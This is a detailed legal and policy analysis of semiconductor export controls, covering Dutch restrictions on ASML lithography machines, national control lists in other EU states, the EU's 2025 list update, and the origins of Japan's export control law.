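In 2018 the Dutch government approved a licence to export EUV technology to China, according to *Why ASML is the EU’s most Important Bargaining Chip*, an analysis from IEP@BU, a policy institute at Bocconi University in Milan. The likely buyer was Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), a chipmaker in Shanghai.

American officials first looked for a way to block the sale themselves and found none, according to a Reuters investigation reported by NL Times (2020). They then lobbied the Dutch in at least four rounds of talks. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the sale with Prime Minister Mark Rutte in June 2019. The licence expired unused on 30 June. On 18 July Rutte visited the White House, where a national security official gave him an intelligence report on what might follow if China obtained the technology. Alper (*Trump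 administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*) found no new licence in the Dutch foreign ministry's public database for the eight weeks after the old one expired, when the ministry would normally have considered a renewal.

The government did not need a new rule for this, and it did not have to give public reasons. A ministry spokeswoman told Reuters only that the government had sovereign discretion over dual-use licences. The government also does not seem to have openly refused the application. When a parliamentary committee asked about it in September 2020, the trade minister, Kaag (2020), said the cabinet never gives information about pending applications, but she made a one-time exception in a confidential annex for members of parliament. So the application was apparently still pending more than a year after the first licence had lapsed.

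The American ambassador, Pete Hoekstra, spoke more freely. "We have made it very clear to the Dutch," he told a Dutch newspaper, according to DutchNews.nl's *US ambassador confirms pressure to refuse ASML export licence for China* (2020). The Chinese government warned the Dutch government over the missing licence, according to eeNews Analog's *China warns Netherlands over blocked ASML export*.

On 18 December 2020 the Dutch cabinet adopted a special framework for judging exports of chip technology and informed parliament in confidence. The public learned its contents two years later from a letter to parliament, *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking* (2022). The framework has three goals: to keep Dutch goods out of unwanted uses such as weapons, to avoid unwanted strategic dependencies, and to preserve Dutch technological leadership and Western standards.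 In the letter, trade minister Liesje Schreinemacher wrote that the ordinary test for dual-use exports was inadequate for chip technology, which is used in everything from refrigerators to military systems.

This framework governed decisions on licence applications. It could not require a company to apply for a licence if its product was not on any list, and ASML continued to ship DUV machines to China.

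### The letter of March 2023

Bloomberg reported in July 2022 that the United States also wanted ASML to stop selling DUV machines to China. Members of parliament asked Schreinemacher whether Don Graves, the US deputy commerce secretary, had made this request to her in person on 1 June. The Dutch government replied that the conversation was confidential. In December 2022, Schreinemacher told parliament that the American rules of that October affected Dutch companies only indirectly, through their American subsidiaries and American staff.

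On 8 March 2023, about six weeks after the understanding with Washington and Tokyo, she announced a Dutch control in another letter to parliament, the Dutch government's *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking* (2023). The control would cover a few technologies in which the Netherlands had a unique and leading position, including the most advanced immersion DUV machines and some deposition equipment, which lays thin films of material on a wafer.

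Schreinemacher wrote in the letter that she would have preferred a multilateral control, because it would be the most effective, and that the Netherlands would propose one in the Wassenaar Arrangement. But Russia could block the proposal, and she thought agreement unlikely. The cabinet considered the control too urgent to wait, so it would set up a national list at the same time, as the EU regulation allows.

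She also doubted that other EU states would follow. They could apply the Dutch list to their own exporters under Article 10 of the regulation, but nobody had yet used that article, and few member states had companies that made such machines. To win their support, the government had spent the previous months explaining its plans to the Commission and the other members.

The letter did not mention the United States, Japan or China, as CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls* pointed out. It referred only to talks with "international partners", which it said had also shown that additional controls were necessary. ASML's *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023), published the same day, said that the company would need licences for its most advanced immersion machines. ASML took these to be the NXT:2000i and its successors, according to the Internet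 Governance Project's *New Dutch semiconductor export controls, a global regime grows* (2023).

### The order of 23 June 2023

The Dutch government's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), or "Order on advanced production equipment for semiconductors", has seven short articles, a technical annex of less than a page and an explanatory note. Schreinemacher signed it on 23 June 2023, published it in the Government Gazette a week later and set it to take effect on 1 September.

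The order rests on Article 9 of the EU regulation and Article 4 of the Dutch Strategic Goods Decree. The Netherlands had already used Article 4 to put the Article 9 power into Dutch law, authorising the trade minister to ban exports of unlisted dual-use items or require a licence for them. The minister could therefore impose the controls by ministerial order. Parliament received letters, held debates and put questions, but it did not have to pass an act or vote on the list.

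The central provision prohibits exporting the listed equipment from the Netherlands without a licence from the minister. The exporter applies to Dutch customs and must name the destination, the recipient and the end user. Customs may ask for the sales contract and a statement of what the buyer will do with the machine. The minister may attach conditions to a licence and may withdraw it, for instance if the exporter gave false information or broke the conditions. She may also withdraw it for reasons of foreign and security policy, even if the exporter has done nothing wrong.

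Besides lithography machines, the annex lists:

- EUV pellicles, the thin membranes that keep dust off the pattern in an EUV machine, and the equipment for making them
- machines that deposit certain metals in a transistor one layer of atoms at a time
- machines that grow crystalline layers of silicon or silicon-germanium at 685 degrees Celsius or less
- machines that fill gaps narrower than 25 nanometres between metal lines with insulating material
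- the software and technology for all of these, and specially designed parts and accessories

One line of the annex, covering lithography machines with a wavelength below 193 nanometres (EUV machines), had no effect. The corresponding entries of Annex I already controlled these machines, and the annex's heading excludes everything those entries control. The ministry removed the line in 2024.

#### The public-security argument

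Article 9 requires a reason of public security. According to the explanatory note, the listed machines are used to make chips with an advanced architecture, which can make a crucial contribution to certain military applications and can be used to develop advanced weapons, including weapons of mass destruction. The government must therefore be able to check the end user and the end use before a machine is exported, because exports without such a check would affect public security, "including international peace and stability".

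This argument fits the broad reading of public security in the *Werner* judgment. It also needed less proof than the catch-all control in Article 4 of the EU regulation would have required. The minister had to show only that chips from such machines could have military uses, not that a particular Chinese plant supplied the armed forces.

The note does not give technological leadership, one of the cabinet's three goals in the framework of 2020, as a reason for the order. Of the three, only the prevention of unwanted uses is plainly a matter of public security. Technological leadership is closer to industrial policy, which Article 9 does not mention. The nearest the note comes to it is an unexplained reference to other significant long-term effects on the public security of the Netherlands and its allies. Yet according to the March letter, officials weigh all three goals when they decide on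 a licence, so applications are judged on broader grounds than those given for listing the machines.

The note also calls the order proportionate, given the security risks and the exceptional Dutch position in the chip industry. The ministry expected 24 licence applications at the start and 20 a year afterwards, from a very small number of companies. It estimated that the paperwork would cost the companies a one-off €188,000 to €334,000, then at most €54,000 a year. These estimates exclude lost sales, which were by far the larger risk for ASML.

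### The extensions of 2024 and 2025

The ministry had described its choice of equipment as "surgical", but the Dutch government (2023) wrote in answers to members of parliament in spring 2023 that it would consider further measures if exports of more common technology turned out to harm security.

The United States acted first, when the Bureau of Industry and Security revised its controls on chipmaking equipment in October 2023 to cover two older ASML models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. ASML builds these machines in the Netherlands, but they contain some American parts. ASML now needed a US licence to send one to a Chinese plant that made advanced chips, however small the American share of the machine. The rule exempted machines that the exporting country had put on its own control list.

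The Netherlands put the two models on its control list eleven months later. Schreinemacher's successor, Reinette Klever, signed the *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024) on 2 September 2024. It added immersion machines with an overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres. From then on, ASML applied to The Hague instead of Washington for licences to export the two models.

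The extension changed which government decided on licences more than it changed what needed one. Sales to advanced Chinese plants now needed a Dutch licence instead of an American one. The Dutch licence requirement was wider in that it applied to every buyer outside the EU, including those whose plants made only older kinds of chip. The ministry expected nine applications at first and five a year after that.

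Klever published the order on a Friday, and it took effect the next day. The companies had known of it in advance, and according to the explanatory note, the short interval was meant to spare them serious disadvantages. The 2023 order had taken effect two months after publication. The government could extend the control faster this time because the legal basis and the form of the list already existed.

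The next extension followed another American rule. In December 2024 Washington widened its controls on foreign-made chipmaking tools that contain US technology, but exempted some allies. In its memorandum *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024), The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, expected Japan and the Netherlands to announce related controls in exchange. Klever signed the Dutch government's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025) six weeks later, on 13 January, and it took effect on 1 April 2025.

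This order reached well beyond lithography. It added:

- inspection systems that can find defects of 21 nanometres or less on a patterned wafer
- systems that measure the alignment of layers to within half a nanometre
- two kinds of cleaning equipment
- seven further kinds of deposition equipment
- software that calculates and improves the patterns for DUV machines
- equipment that raises the output of a listed DUV machine by at least 1 per cent

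Chip plants need inspection and measurement tools to find out why their chips fail. Klever's ministry justified the additions much as before. The Dutch government said in *Klever* (2025), its press statement on the order, that these tools could be combined with technology from other countries to make advanced chips, and that the risks of exporting them without a check had grown.

Part of this list is now EU law. On 15 November 2025, an update of Annex I added the newer immersion machines, some of the deposition equipment and the EUV pellicles. The Dutch government's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025) removed them from the national list. The older immersion machines, the inspection and measurement systems and the cleaning equipment are still controlled only under the national list.

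### A control that names no country

None of the orders mentions China or any Chinese company. The licence requirement applies to all destinations outside the EU, so ASML also needs a licence to send a listed machine to Taiwan, South Korea or the United States. Ministers call this "country-neutral". Schreinemacher used the term in April 2023 in a letter to parliament about a Chinese warning over the planned controls (Dutch government, *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking*, 2023), and her successors have continued to use it.

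In June 2026 the current trade minister, Sjoerdsma (2026), told parliament that this neutrality follows from the EU regulation. That is largely true for items in Annex I but not for a national list, because Article 3 would have let the Dutch government limit its order to China, which it chose not to do.

The Dutch government had good reasons to avoid naming China. A neutral rule gives Beijing less of a pretext for retaliation and keeps buyers from getting round the control by ordering through a third country. It also creates extra paperwork for the government on sales that raise no concern, but with about 20 applications a year the burden was small.

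The order is country-neutral, but officials consider the destination when they decide on an application, along with the machine's properties, what it can do and who will use it. Under the same order, they can license a machine for a plant in Taiwan and refuse one for a plant in China. The EUV entry in Annex I is also country-neutral, yet the government has not let any EUV machine go to China since the 2018 licence lapsed.

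Ministers also insist, with some justification, that the order is not an export ban. Unlike the American rules, it contains no presumption of denial, and a Chinese buyer can obtain a listed machine if the government judges the risk acceptable. But outsiders cannot easily tell how often this happens or why, since the government does not discuss individual companies or applications.

The Dutch list describes machines, not buyers, so it has no counterpart to the US Entity List. A Chinese company with military connections can buy unlisted equipment unless the authorities use the catch-all control. The Dutch television programme Nieuwsuur (2025) asked ASML about five shipments from 2024 to Chinese customers that the programme had linked to the defence industry, including what the products were and whether ASML had received licences for them. If the goods were below the technical thresholds, the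 orders on chipmaking machines did not require licences.

Deliveries to other EU countries are exempt as well. The order defines an export as taking goods out of the EU's customs territory, so ASML can send a machine to a plant in Germany or a laboratory in Belgium without a licence, as the law firm Baker McKenzie (2023) explained. Whether the machine can later be exported from there depends on that country's controls.

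### Spare parts and servicing

A lithography machine needs new parts, software updates and expert help for as long as it runs. By the time the Netherlands adopted its controls, Chinese plants already owned many DUV machines, so the rules on servicing mattered almost as much as the rules on new sales.

The Dutch orders restrict servicing by controlling the specially designed parts, software and technology that a service engineer brings or sends, rather than through a separate ban. In export control law, "technology" means technical knowledge such as manuals and drawings. Klever (2024) confirmed that the government controls servicing this way in *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt)*, her answers to a member of parliament. When the September 2024 order added the older immersion machines, it therefore also covered their spare parts, including parts for machines that ASML had sold years earlier without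 needing a Dutch licence.

The orders do not require a licence for an ordinary screw or cable that fits many machines, because it is not "specially designed". They also do not prohibit an engineer's labour as such, whereas the American rule forbids US persons to support advanced Chinese plants without a licence. In practice this difference is probably small, because an engineer can do little to such a machine without its software, its parts or ASML's technical knowledge.

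The 2025 order tightened the rules for machines already in China by listing equipment that raises their output by 1 per cent or more. ASML can therefore apply to keep a machine running at its present speed but need separate permission to make it faster. The order also added the Dutch Strategic Services Act as a second legal basis. The explanatory note describes this as legal tidying, and the central prohibition still covers only exports.

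Bloomberg had reported in August 2024 that the government planned to let ASML's licences for spare parts and servicing in China lapse. When asked about this, Klever said that requiring a licence did not mean licences would no longer be granted, and that officials would assess each application by the goods, the stated use and the user. She neither confirmed nor denied the plan. By refusing parts, the government could gradually disable machines it had once allowed ASML to sell.

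### Dutch security and American pressure

Each minister responsible has described the controls as the Netherlands' own decision about its security. "We've taken this step on national security grounds," Schreinemacher said when she published the first order, in the Dutch government's *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023). The Dutch government's *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) reports that Klever gave the same reason for the 2024 extension and added that the country's leading position brought responsibilities.

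Laurens Dassen, a member of parliament for the pro-European party Volt, challenged this account in September 2024. He argued that Chinese companies could make advanced chips only by combining older ASML machines with advanced American etching equipment. Yet American firms could still sell that equipment to China after Washington had pressed the Dutch to stop the EUV sale. The United States did not restrict it until October 2022, and according to Dassen did so only because Dutch companies had demanded equal treatment. He asked why the Netherlands had given up its sales first if the danger was Chinese chips in Chinese weapons.

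Dassen also argued that China depended on Europe for few technologies, perhaps only lithography, and that cutting off supply would push China to develop its own machines. Europe would then lose leverage that it might need to gain access to Chinese technology. He also asked what the United States had offered in return for the closing of such an important market.

Klever answered little of this. She would not discuss talks with foreign partners, but acknowledged that the Netherlands shared their concerns and wanted a level playing field for its companies. She wrote that each country ultimately makes its own assessment. She only took note of his view on the bargaining chip, and repeated that the measure was country-neutral and not a ban.

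The timing supports the critics. The letter of March 2023 came five months after the American rules of October 2022. The extension of September 2024 covered the same machines that Washington had singled out in October 2023, although Klever attributed it to "advancing insight" into what older machines could do. The order of January 2025 came six weeks after an American rule that rewarded allies for acting. The Dutch government is very unlikely to have chosen the same machines in the same order without American pressure.

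The security argument could still be sound, because a government can come to share a concern that an ally raised first, and the cabinet had adopted its own framework for chip technology almost two years before the American rules. The orders could also still be lawful, since the test under Article 9 is whether a control serves public security, regardless of who suggested it. By listing the older DUV machines, the Netherlands also took back from Washington the decision over their export from Dutch territory, a gain that Klever would not discuss.

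The government has since taken a firmer position. In July 2026 Sjoerdsma (2026), in *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*, agreed with a member of parliament that foreign pressure and unproven allegations must not steer Dutch export controls. The member's question followed a Bloomberg report that American officials feared China had obtained an EUV machine. ASML denied selling one, and Sjoerdsma saw no grounds for enforcement action. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reported that he told parliament that November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" over the MATCH Act, a US bill that would force allies to adopt tighter controls.

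## National lists in other member states and the EU list update of 2025

The Dutch order of June 2023 was one of several national measures on technology that Annex I did not cover. Spain adopted a list a month before the Netherlands, and Lithuania adopted one five days after the Netherlands. France, Finland and Germany controlled chip or quantum technology in 2024. These lists differed in the items and destinations they covered. In September 2025 the European Commission added many of these items to Annex I, although the Wassenaar Arrangement had never agreed to list them.

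### Germany's national list

Germany had its own entries long before the dispute over chips, including the vacuum furnaces in the *Werner* case. The European Commission's *Information Note* (2026), which collects the optional controls that member states have reported, describes three German powers over items outside Annex I:

- Under the Foreign Trade and Payments Ordinance, exporters need a licence for anything in Part I, Section B of the German export control list. This is Germany's national control list.
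- Under another section of the ordinance, the licensing office, BAFA, can require a licence for an item that may be meant for a nuclear installation in one of nine named countries.
- Under Section 6 of the Foreign Trade and Payments Act, the authorities can restrict a single transaction to avert a danger to Germany's essential security interests, the peaceful coexistence of nations, Germany's foreign relations, or public order and security.

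The grounds in Section 6 differ little from "public security", the ground in Article 9 of the EU regulation. They also include foreign relations, but the court in *Werner* interpreted public security broadly enough to cover those.

In July 2024 the German government extended the national list to chip and quantum technology. The entries in force in May 2026 cover:

- two kinds of dry etching machine, which remove material from a wafer with gases or plasma
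- scanning electron microscopes that can photograph a finished chip in enough detail to recover its design, and software that turns the pictures back into a circuit layout
- the technology for making chips with gate-all-around transistors, the newest design, in which the gate surrounds the channel that carries the current
- chips, amplifiers, cooling systems and test equipment that work close to absolute zero, as many quantum computers require
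- quantum computers above set thresholds, with their components, software and technology

The entries are as technical as Wassenaar's. One kind of etching machine needs a licence if it removes silicon-germanium at least 100 times as readily as silicon, a property that helps manufacturers make gate-all-around transistors. A quantum computer with 34 to 99 qubits, its basic units, needs a licence only if a standard two-qubit operation fails at most once in 10,000 attempts. For 500 to 699 qubits the limit is four failures in 1,000, and machines with 2,000 or more qubits need a licence whatever their error rate.

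Most of the new entries exempt exports to the low-risk destinations in the EU's general licence, which include the United States and Japan. A German company therefore needs a licence to send a listed etching machine to China or Taiwan, but not to the United States. The Dutch government instead required licences for every destination outside the EU.

Other entries on the German list name the countries they apply to. Exporters need a licence to send certain heavy trailers to Pakistan, helicopters to Cuba and large trucks to Iran. The EU has imposed sanctions on Iran, but it has no arms embargo on Pakistan or Cuba. These entries suggest that Germany can single out a country without using sanctions. Under Article 3 of the EU regulation, Germany could probably have written an entry for China alone, so its reasons for not doing so were more likely political than legal.

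### Spain, France, Finland and Italy

Spain's May 2023 list covered quantum computing, additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) and other emerging technologies. By July 2026 it also included equipment for making and inspecting chips, according to Global Sanctions.

France followed in February 2024 with a ministerial order on quantum computers and on equipment for designing, making and testing advanced electronic components. The government amended it in March 2025.

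Finland published a draft list in November 2023 and put the final version into a 2024 act. The EU added most of the Finnish entries to its own list in 2025. The remaining entries cover high-performance chips, such as the graphics processors companies use to train AI models, and related computers and technology. Finland controlled some of the chips themselves, while the Dutch orders covered only chipmaking equipment.

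Since July 2023, Italy has used Article 9 to require a licence for exports of aircraft piston engines and their parts to Armenia, Iran, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. The decree covers engines for drones, so the government was probably trying to stop them from reaching Russia through third countries. The decree is also a second example of a member state naming particular countries in a national control.

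Lithuania restricted the widest range of goods. It banned road exports of a long list of products, including all chips and chipmaking machines, across its borders with non-EU countries. The list uses broad customs categories instead of technical thresholds, so it covers simple chips as well as advanced ones. The ban was meant to limit the ability of foreign states to wage war in Ukraine.

### Whether states apply one another's lists

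Article 10 covers only lists that the Commission has published in a compilation. The first compilation, in October 2023, contained two national lists. The July 2026 compilation contained three, from Spain, the Netherlands and Finland.

Germany, France and Italy did not contribute to the 2026 compilation, although the Commission had described their controls in its information note two months earlier. The two publications have different legal effects. The European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024) explains that the information note has no particular legal effect in other member states. Other governments could therefore use Article 10 to apply the Dutch list of 2026, but not German entries that appeared only in the note.

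There is some evidence that governments have used Article 10. According to the White Paper, a majority of member states were applying the first compilation or planning to do so by January 2024. They generally treated it as a catch-all control, in which the authority tells an individual exporter, normally in private, that a certain sale needs a licence. The Commission named no state, company or product, and it did not distinguish governments already applying the compilation from those only planning to.

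National law partly explains this preference. Bulgaria's export control act expressly requires a licence when the conditions of Article 10 are met. Other states told their exporters individually because their laws did not allow them to publish a general rule under Article 10. Some states had no legal basis for adopting a national list under Article 9 either.

This secrecy makes it hard to judge how well Article 10 works. The May 2026 information note has sections on many optional controls but none on Article 10. Governments must report refusals based on another state's list, but not approvals or decisions not to apply the list. The Dutch government may therefore learn that another state has refused to license a machine on the Dutch list, but not that the same state has allowed several others to be exported.

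Individual notices also work only for exporters that the authority knows about. The Commission warned that the notices were burdensome to administer and might miss some companies selling the same item. A published list applies to every exporter from the day it takes effect.

### How unevenly states have adopted optional controls

The Commission's information note shows how much the rules still differ between member states. The table compares four optional controls relevant to chipmaking equipment. The totals count Belgium even where only some of its regions have adopted a control.

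| Optional control | States reporting it, of 27 | Germany | Netherlands | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for an unlisted item if the exporter suspects a use covered by the catch-all (Article 4) | 16 | No | No | No |
| National controls for public security or human rights (Article 9) | 19 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Licence for certain transfers to another member state when the item will then leave the EU (Article 11) | 14 | Yes | Yes | No |
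| Control on technical assistance with unlisted items (Article 8) | 7 | No | Yes, for weapons of mass destruction | No |

The figure for Article 9 overstates how many states control additional items. Ten of the 19 states reported only a general power or procedure. The other nine described particular items or referred to a list: Germany, Spain, France, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Finland and Sweden. Some of these lists have little to do with advanced technology. Latvia's, for example, includes air guns and night-vision sights.

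Eight states, including Belgium, reported no Article 9 controls. If ASML sends an older immersion machine to Belgium, a later export from there needs a licence only if the Belgian authorities impose the requirement, for example through an individual notice under Article 10.

The White Paper calls this kind of detour "forum shopping". Article 11 allows governments to control some of these transfers, but Spain and France told the Commission that they had not adopted this option.

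Few governments control servicing. Only seven reported rules on technical assistance with unlisted items, and the Dutch rule applies only to help with weapons of mass destruction and the missiles that deliver them. To restrict servicing of machines on its national list, the Netherlands relies on its controls on parts, software and technology.

### The White Paper of January 2024

The Commission wrote in the White Paper that the EU lacked the legal provisions to adopt uniform export controls independently of the regimes, "except in very limited areas". The main exception was the Article 5 procedure for surveillance technology, which the member states had never used.

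The Commission was describing the existing regulation, which the Parliament and the Council could still amend. The EU therefore had the authority to act, but it could not do so quickly.

The problem had become urgent because Russia was blocking new controls at Wassenaar and governments were responding with national lists, which they did not have to discuss with one another beforehand. The Commission also said that it would have to defend any one state's control if another country challenged it at the World Trade Organization. It added that a government acting alone was more exposed to pressure from allies seeking matching controls and from countries threatening retaliation. The Commission named no government, but its description fits the Netherlands well.

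It offered two ways to put blocked items into Annex I:

- The Commission could propose an amendment for the Parliament and the Council to adopt through the ordinary legislative procedure.
- It could adopt a delegated act if the member states confirmed that they had taken on international commitments to control the items.

The Commission limited both options to items that member states had supported in the regimes but other regime members had blocked. Unlike in 2016, it did not ask for the power to choose items itself. But it did ask whether the EU needed a new legal provision to adopt common controls more quickly.

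It also proposed a forum for senior officials to discuss export controls, and promised a recommendation on coordinating national lists. Governments would give notice of a new list before adopting it and let others comment. The Commission published the recommendation in April 2025, nine months after Germany had extended its list. All the actions it suggested were voluntary, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes its recommendation on coordination of national export control lists*.

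### The delegated act of September 2025

The Commission chose to update the list by delegated act. On 23 May 2025 the member states informed it that they had all accepted commitments to control additional items. The Commission sent documents to the Parliament and the Council on 5 June, consulted the member states' experts a week later and adopted the act on 8 September. Neither the Parliament nor the Council objected within the two months allowed. The Commission published the new list on 14 November, and it took effect the next day.

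The additions to the EU list, as reported in ChemRadar's *Update to the EU Control List of Dual-Use Items*, closely resemble the national lists. They include quantum computers and their low-temperature components, advanced computing chips, scanning electron microscopes, and equipment for lithography, etching and deposition. Finland reported that the update had replaced all but a few of its national entries. Denmark withdrew its entire national list in March 2026 and aligned its controls with Annex I (Lester, 2026, *Denmark adopts EU export control list and withdraws national control list*).

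The act removed most of the difficulties with national lists for these items. Every member state had to require a licence from the same day, and exporters could read the same entry in every official EU language. A company could no longer avoid the control by exporting from another member state. The EU-wide rules on technical assistance also began to apply, though only where there was a link to one of the uses in Article 4. But like the rest of Annex I, the new entries could not single out China.

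#### How blocked items became commitments

Article 17 requires commitments that the member states have accepted as members of the regimes or by treaty. In earlier updates, these commitments came from decisions that all members of a regime had agreed on.

The third recital of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) gives two grounds for the changes. The first is that the regimes changed their lists in 2024. The second is that the member states have all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement".

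The Commission was more explicit in the memorandum attached to its adopted text, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/* (2025). It wrote that its power under Article 17 extended to commitments that member states had made as members of Wassenaar but that had "not yet been added to the control list". On this reading, a government can accept a commitment as a member of Wassenaar even if Wassenaar as a whole has not agreed to the control.

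The Commission did not explain in either text to whom the member states had made these commitments. The items came from blocked proposals that a group of like-minded states had adopted in coordination in 2024.

#### Arguments for and against this reading

The wording of Article 17 gives the Commission a reasonable case, because it refers to commitments that states have accepted, not to items on a regime's published list. Wassenaar also lets its members control more than the common list requires, so several members can agree among themselves to do so without breaking its rules. All the governments that had accepted the commitments wanted the Commission to act on them.

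This reading is harder to reconcile with the purpose of Article 17. In 2014 the EU justified the faster procedure by saying that updates followed decisions already taken in the regimes, but in 2025 there was no Wassenaar decision on the additional items. If a promise among EU governments is enough, the reference to the regimes barely limits what they can add, because they can create the necessary commitment whenever they all agree.

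The phrase "as members" creates another difficulty, because Cyprus did not belong to Wassenaar when the Commission wrote the White Paper and so could not have accepted commitments as a member. The word "also" in the recital may address this by suggesting that the governments accepted the commitments in some other capacity too. But Article 17 mentions only commitments accepted as members of a regime or by ratifying a treaty.

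In 2025 the Commission waited until all 27 governments had accepted the controls before adding them to the EU list. Under its 2016 proposal for an independent list, which the Council rejected in 2019, the Commission could have selected an item, and a minority of governments might have been unable to stop it. The new procedure replaced a consensus that included Russia with a consensus among EU member states, each of which could still prevent an addition by refusing the commitment.

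Legal commentary on the act has been more practical than critical. The law firm NautaDutilh's *EU export control update* (2025) described it as a decisive move away from reliance on Wassenaar's consensus but raised no objection to its legal basis. Baker McKenzie presented it to clients as one of the regular updates of Annex I. The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* noted that the act included items that EU member states had endorsed but on which the regimes could not agree unanimously.

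These comments are weak evidence that lawyers accept the Commission's reading. Law firms write such notes to tell companies which licences they need, and a company must comply with an EU act unless a court sets it aside. The Parliament and the Council's decision not to object has more political weight, but it could not make the act lawful if the Commission had exceeded its power. Only the EU's courts could settle that question, and they would have to decide whether "commitments" includes promises made outside a regime's own decisions, which the wording leaves open.

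### The 2026 update and the review of the regulation

The Commission has since treated its reading as established. In July 2026, it asked in its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) to keep its power to amend the list for another five years. It wrote that it had used the power to keep the list aligned with both regime decisions and member states' commitments to control additional items uniformly. Because the extension it requested was tacit, the Parliament and the Council did not have to vote on the new interpretation.

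In September 2026 it announced another update on the same two grounds: decisions that three regimes had taken in 2025 and additional commitments by EU governments, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). The additions included equipment for developing and inspecting EUV masks (which carry the pattern the machine prints), single-wafer cleaning equipment, and more advanced computing chips. The cleaning entry may take over part of what the Netherlands had controlled on its own since 2025. The update took effect on 20 November 2026, according to AEB's *Check your material master*.

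The Commission has also begun to review the regulation itself. In its White Paper it had planned the evaluation for early 2025, but it announced the start only in June 2026 (European Commission, 2026). A public consultation ran from July to 15 October. The Commission asked whether the regulation was still fit for purpose and said that changes might be needed to deal with new security threats and reduce the burden on companies, according to MLex's *European Commission seeks feedback on dual-use export controls* (2026).

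The Commission does not appear to have proposed a revision yet. The delegated acts of 2025 and 2026 have made a revision less urgent for items that all 27 governments want to control. If one government refuses, the Commission would still need new legislation to add an item without a regime decision, and the other governments would have to rely on their national lists until then.

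## Japan's Foreign Exchange Act and the 23 items of 2023

Japan sets its own trade policy, so its government can control items outside the regime lists without anyone else's permission. This power comes from the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, which the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) administers. In 2023 METI used the act to require licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment, and it had to amend only one of its own ordinances and some administrative notices to do so. But the act began as a currency law, and in 1969 a court found that it gave the government no power to restrict exports for security reasons.

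### An economic law and the COCOM embargo

The government introduced the act in 1949, during the Allied Occupation, to keep strict control of foreign exchange and trade while the country rebuilt its economy. Article 47 allowed exports with as few restrictions as the act's economic aims required. Article 48 let the Cabinet require ministerial approval for certain exports, but only as far as necessary for the balance of payments and the sound development of trade and the national economy.

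Neither article mentioned security, but when Japan joined COCOM in 1952, the government used them to carry out the committee's embargo on the communist bloc. It put an edited version of COCOM's list into the annex of a Cabinet order, alongside goods such as timber, rice and textiles, which it controlled for other reasons.

A case about this arrangement reached the Tokyo District Court in 1969. The organisers of a Japanese industrial exhibition in Beijing and Shanghai had applied to export about 1,000 exhibits, by their own count. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), METI's predecessor, refused 19 of them, mostly electronic goods, because they were on COCOM's list. The exhibition opened in Beijing without them, and the organisers said China then cancelled the Shanghai part. They sued the state for one million yen over the harm to their reputation.

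The government argued that honouring COCOM was an economic necessity, because Japan's partners would retaliate if it broke the agreement. Japan had obtained nearly 90 per cent of its imported technology from those partners, and the United States alone bought more than 30 per cent of Japan's exports. The government did not claim a power to act for security reasons.

The judges rejected this argument on 8 July 1969, in a judgment that the Courts of Japan publish online. They held that Article 22 of the constitution protects the freedom to export as part of the freedom of business, so officials had to interpret their powers to restrict it narrowly. MITI could refuse an export only if this was "purely and directly necessary" for economic reasons, in the translation by The Nomos Corporation, a Washington firm that studied Japan's controls around 1990. Balancing supply and demand was such a reason,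 but avoiding retaliation was not, because its economic benefit was only indirect. They also held that COCOM's oral agreements were not a treaty and could not bind Japanese exporters by themselves, so the government needed a law that served their purpose to enforce them.

The refusal was therefore unlawful, but the organisers still lost, because damages also required intent or negligence by the minister. The court found neither, because there was no settled case law and MITI had followed an interpretation influential within the government. Since the state had won, it had little reason to appeal. MITI went on enforcing COCOM's list as before, and according to Nomos, exporters rarely questioned its decisions.

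### Toshiba Machine and the amendment of 1987

Parliament added security provisions in 1980, when it relaxed the act's general restrictions on foreign transactions. According to *International Law*, a commentary in the Waseda Bulletin of Comparative Law, these "security clauses" covered capital transactions and services, including the provision of technology. The act still gave only economic grounds for restricting exports of goods.

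That changed after a Japanese company sold machine tools to the Soviet Union. In October 1979 a Soviet trading organisation asked Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Toshiba, for milling machines to make large ship propellers. The machines could control nine axes at once, and both COCOM's rules and Japanese law prohibited their export. Toshiba Machine declared them as simpler two-axis machines and arranged for the buyer to convert them after delivery. It shipped four between December 1982 and June 1983. In June 1984 it sent twelve cutter heads without MITI's approval, and an employee of another trading company carried the software for them to the Soviet Union in a handbag.

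American officials believed that the machines had made Soviet submarines harder to detect. In late December 1986, Fred Iklé, an under secretary of defense, went to Tokyo to demand an investigation, according to *激震・東芝事件から３０年*, a presentation by the Center for Information on Security Trade Control (CISTEC) thirty years after the affair. CISTEC, a non-government body that links exporters with the ministry, was founded in 1989, when Japan was reforming its controls in response to the affair. The sale became public in the spring of 1987, when many Americans already resented Japan's export success. The US trade act of 1988 included sanctions against foreign companies, including Toshiba Machine.

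The criminal case was narrower than the political one because the three-year time limit had expired for the machines themselves. Prosecutors charged the company only over the cutter heads and the software. In March 1988 the Tokyo District Court noted that nobody had proved the machines had hindered international peace and security. It did not examine whether the government could lawfully enforce COCOM's rules through the act, the question at the centre of the 1969 case. The Waseda commentary reports that the defence may have avoided the issue so as not to anger the United States further.

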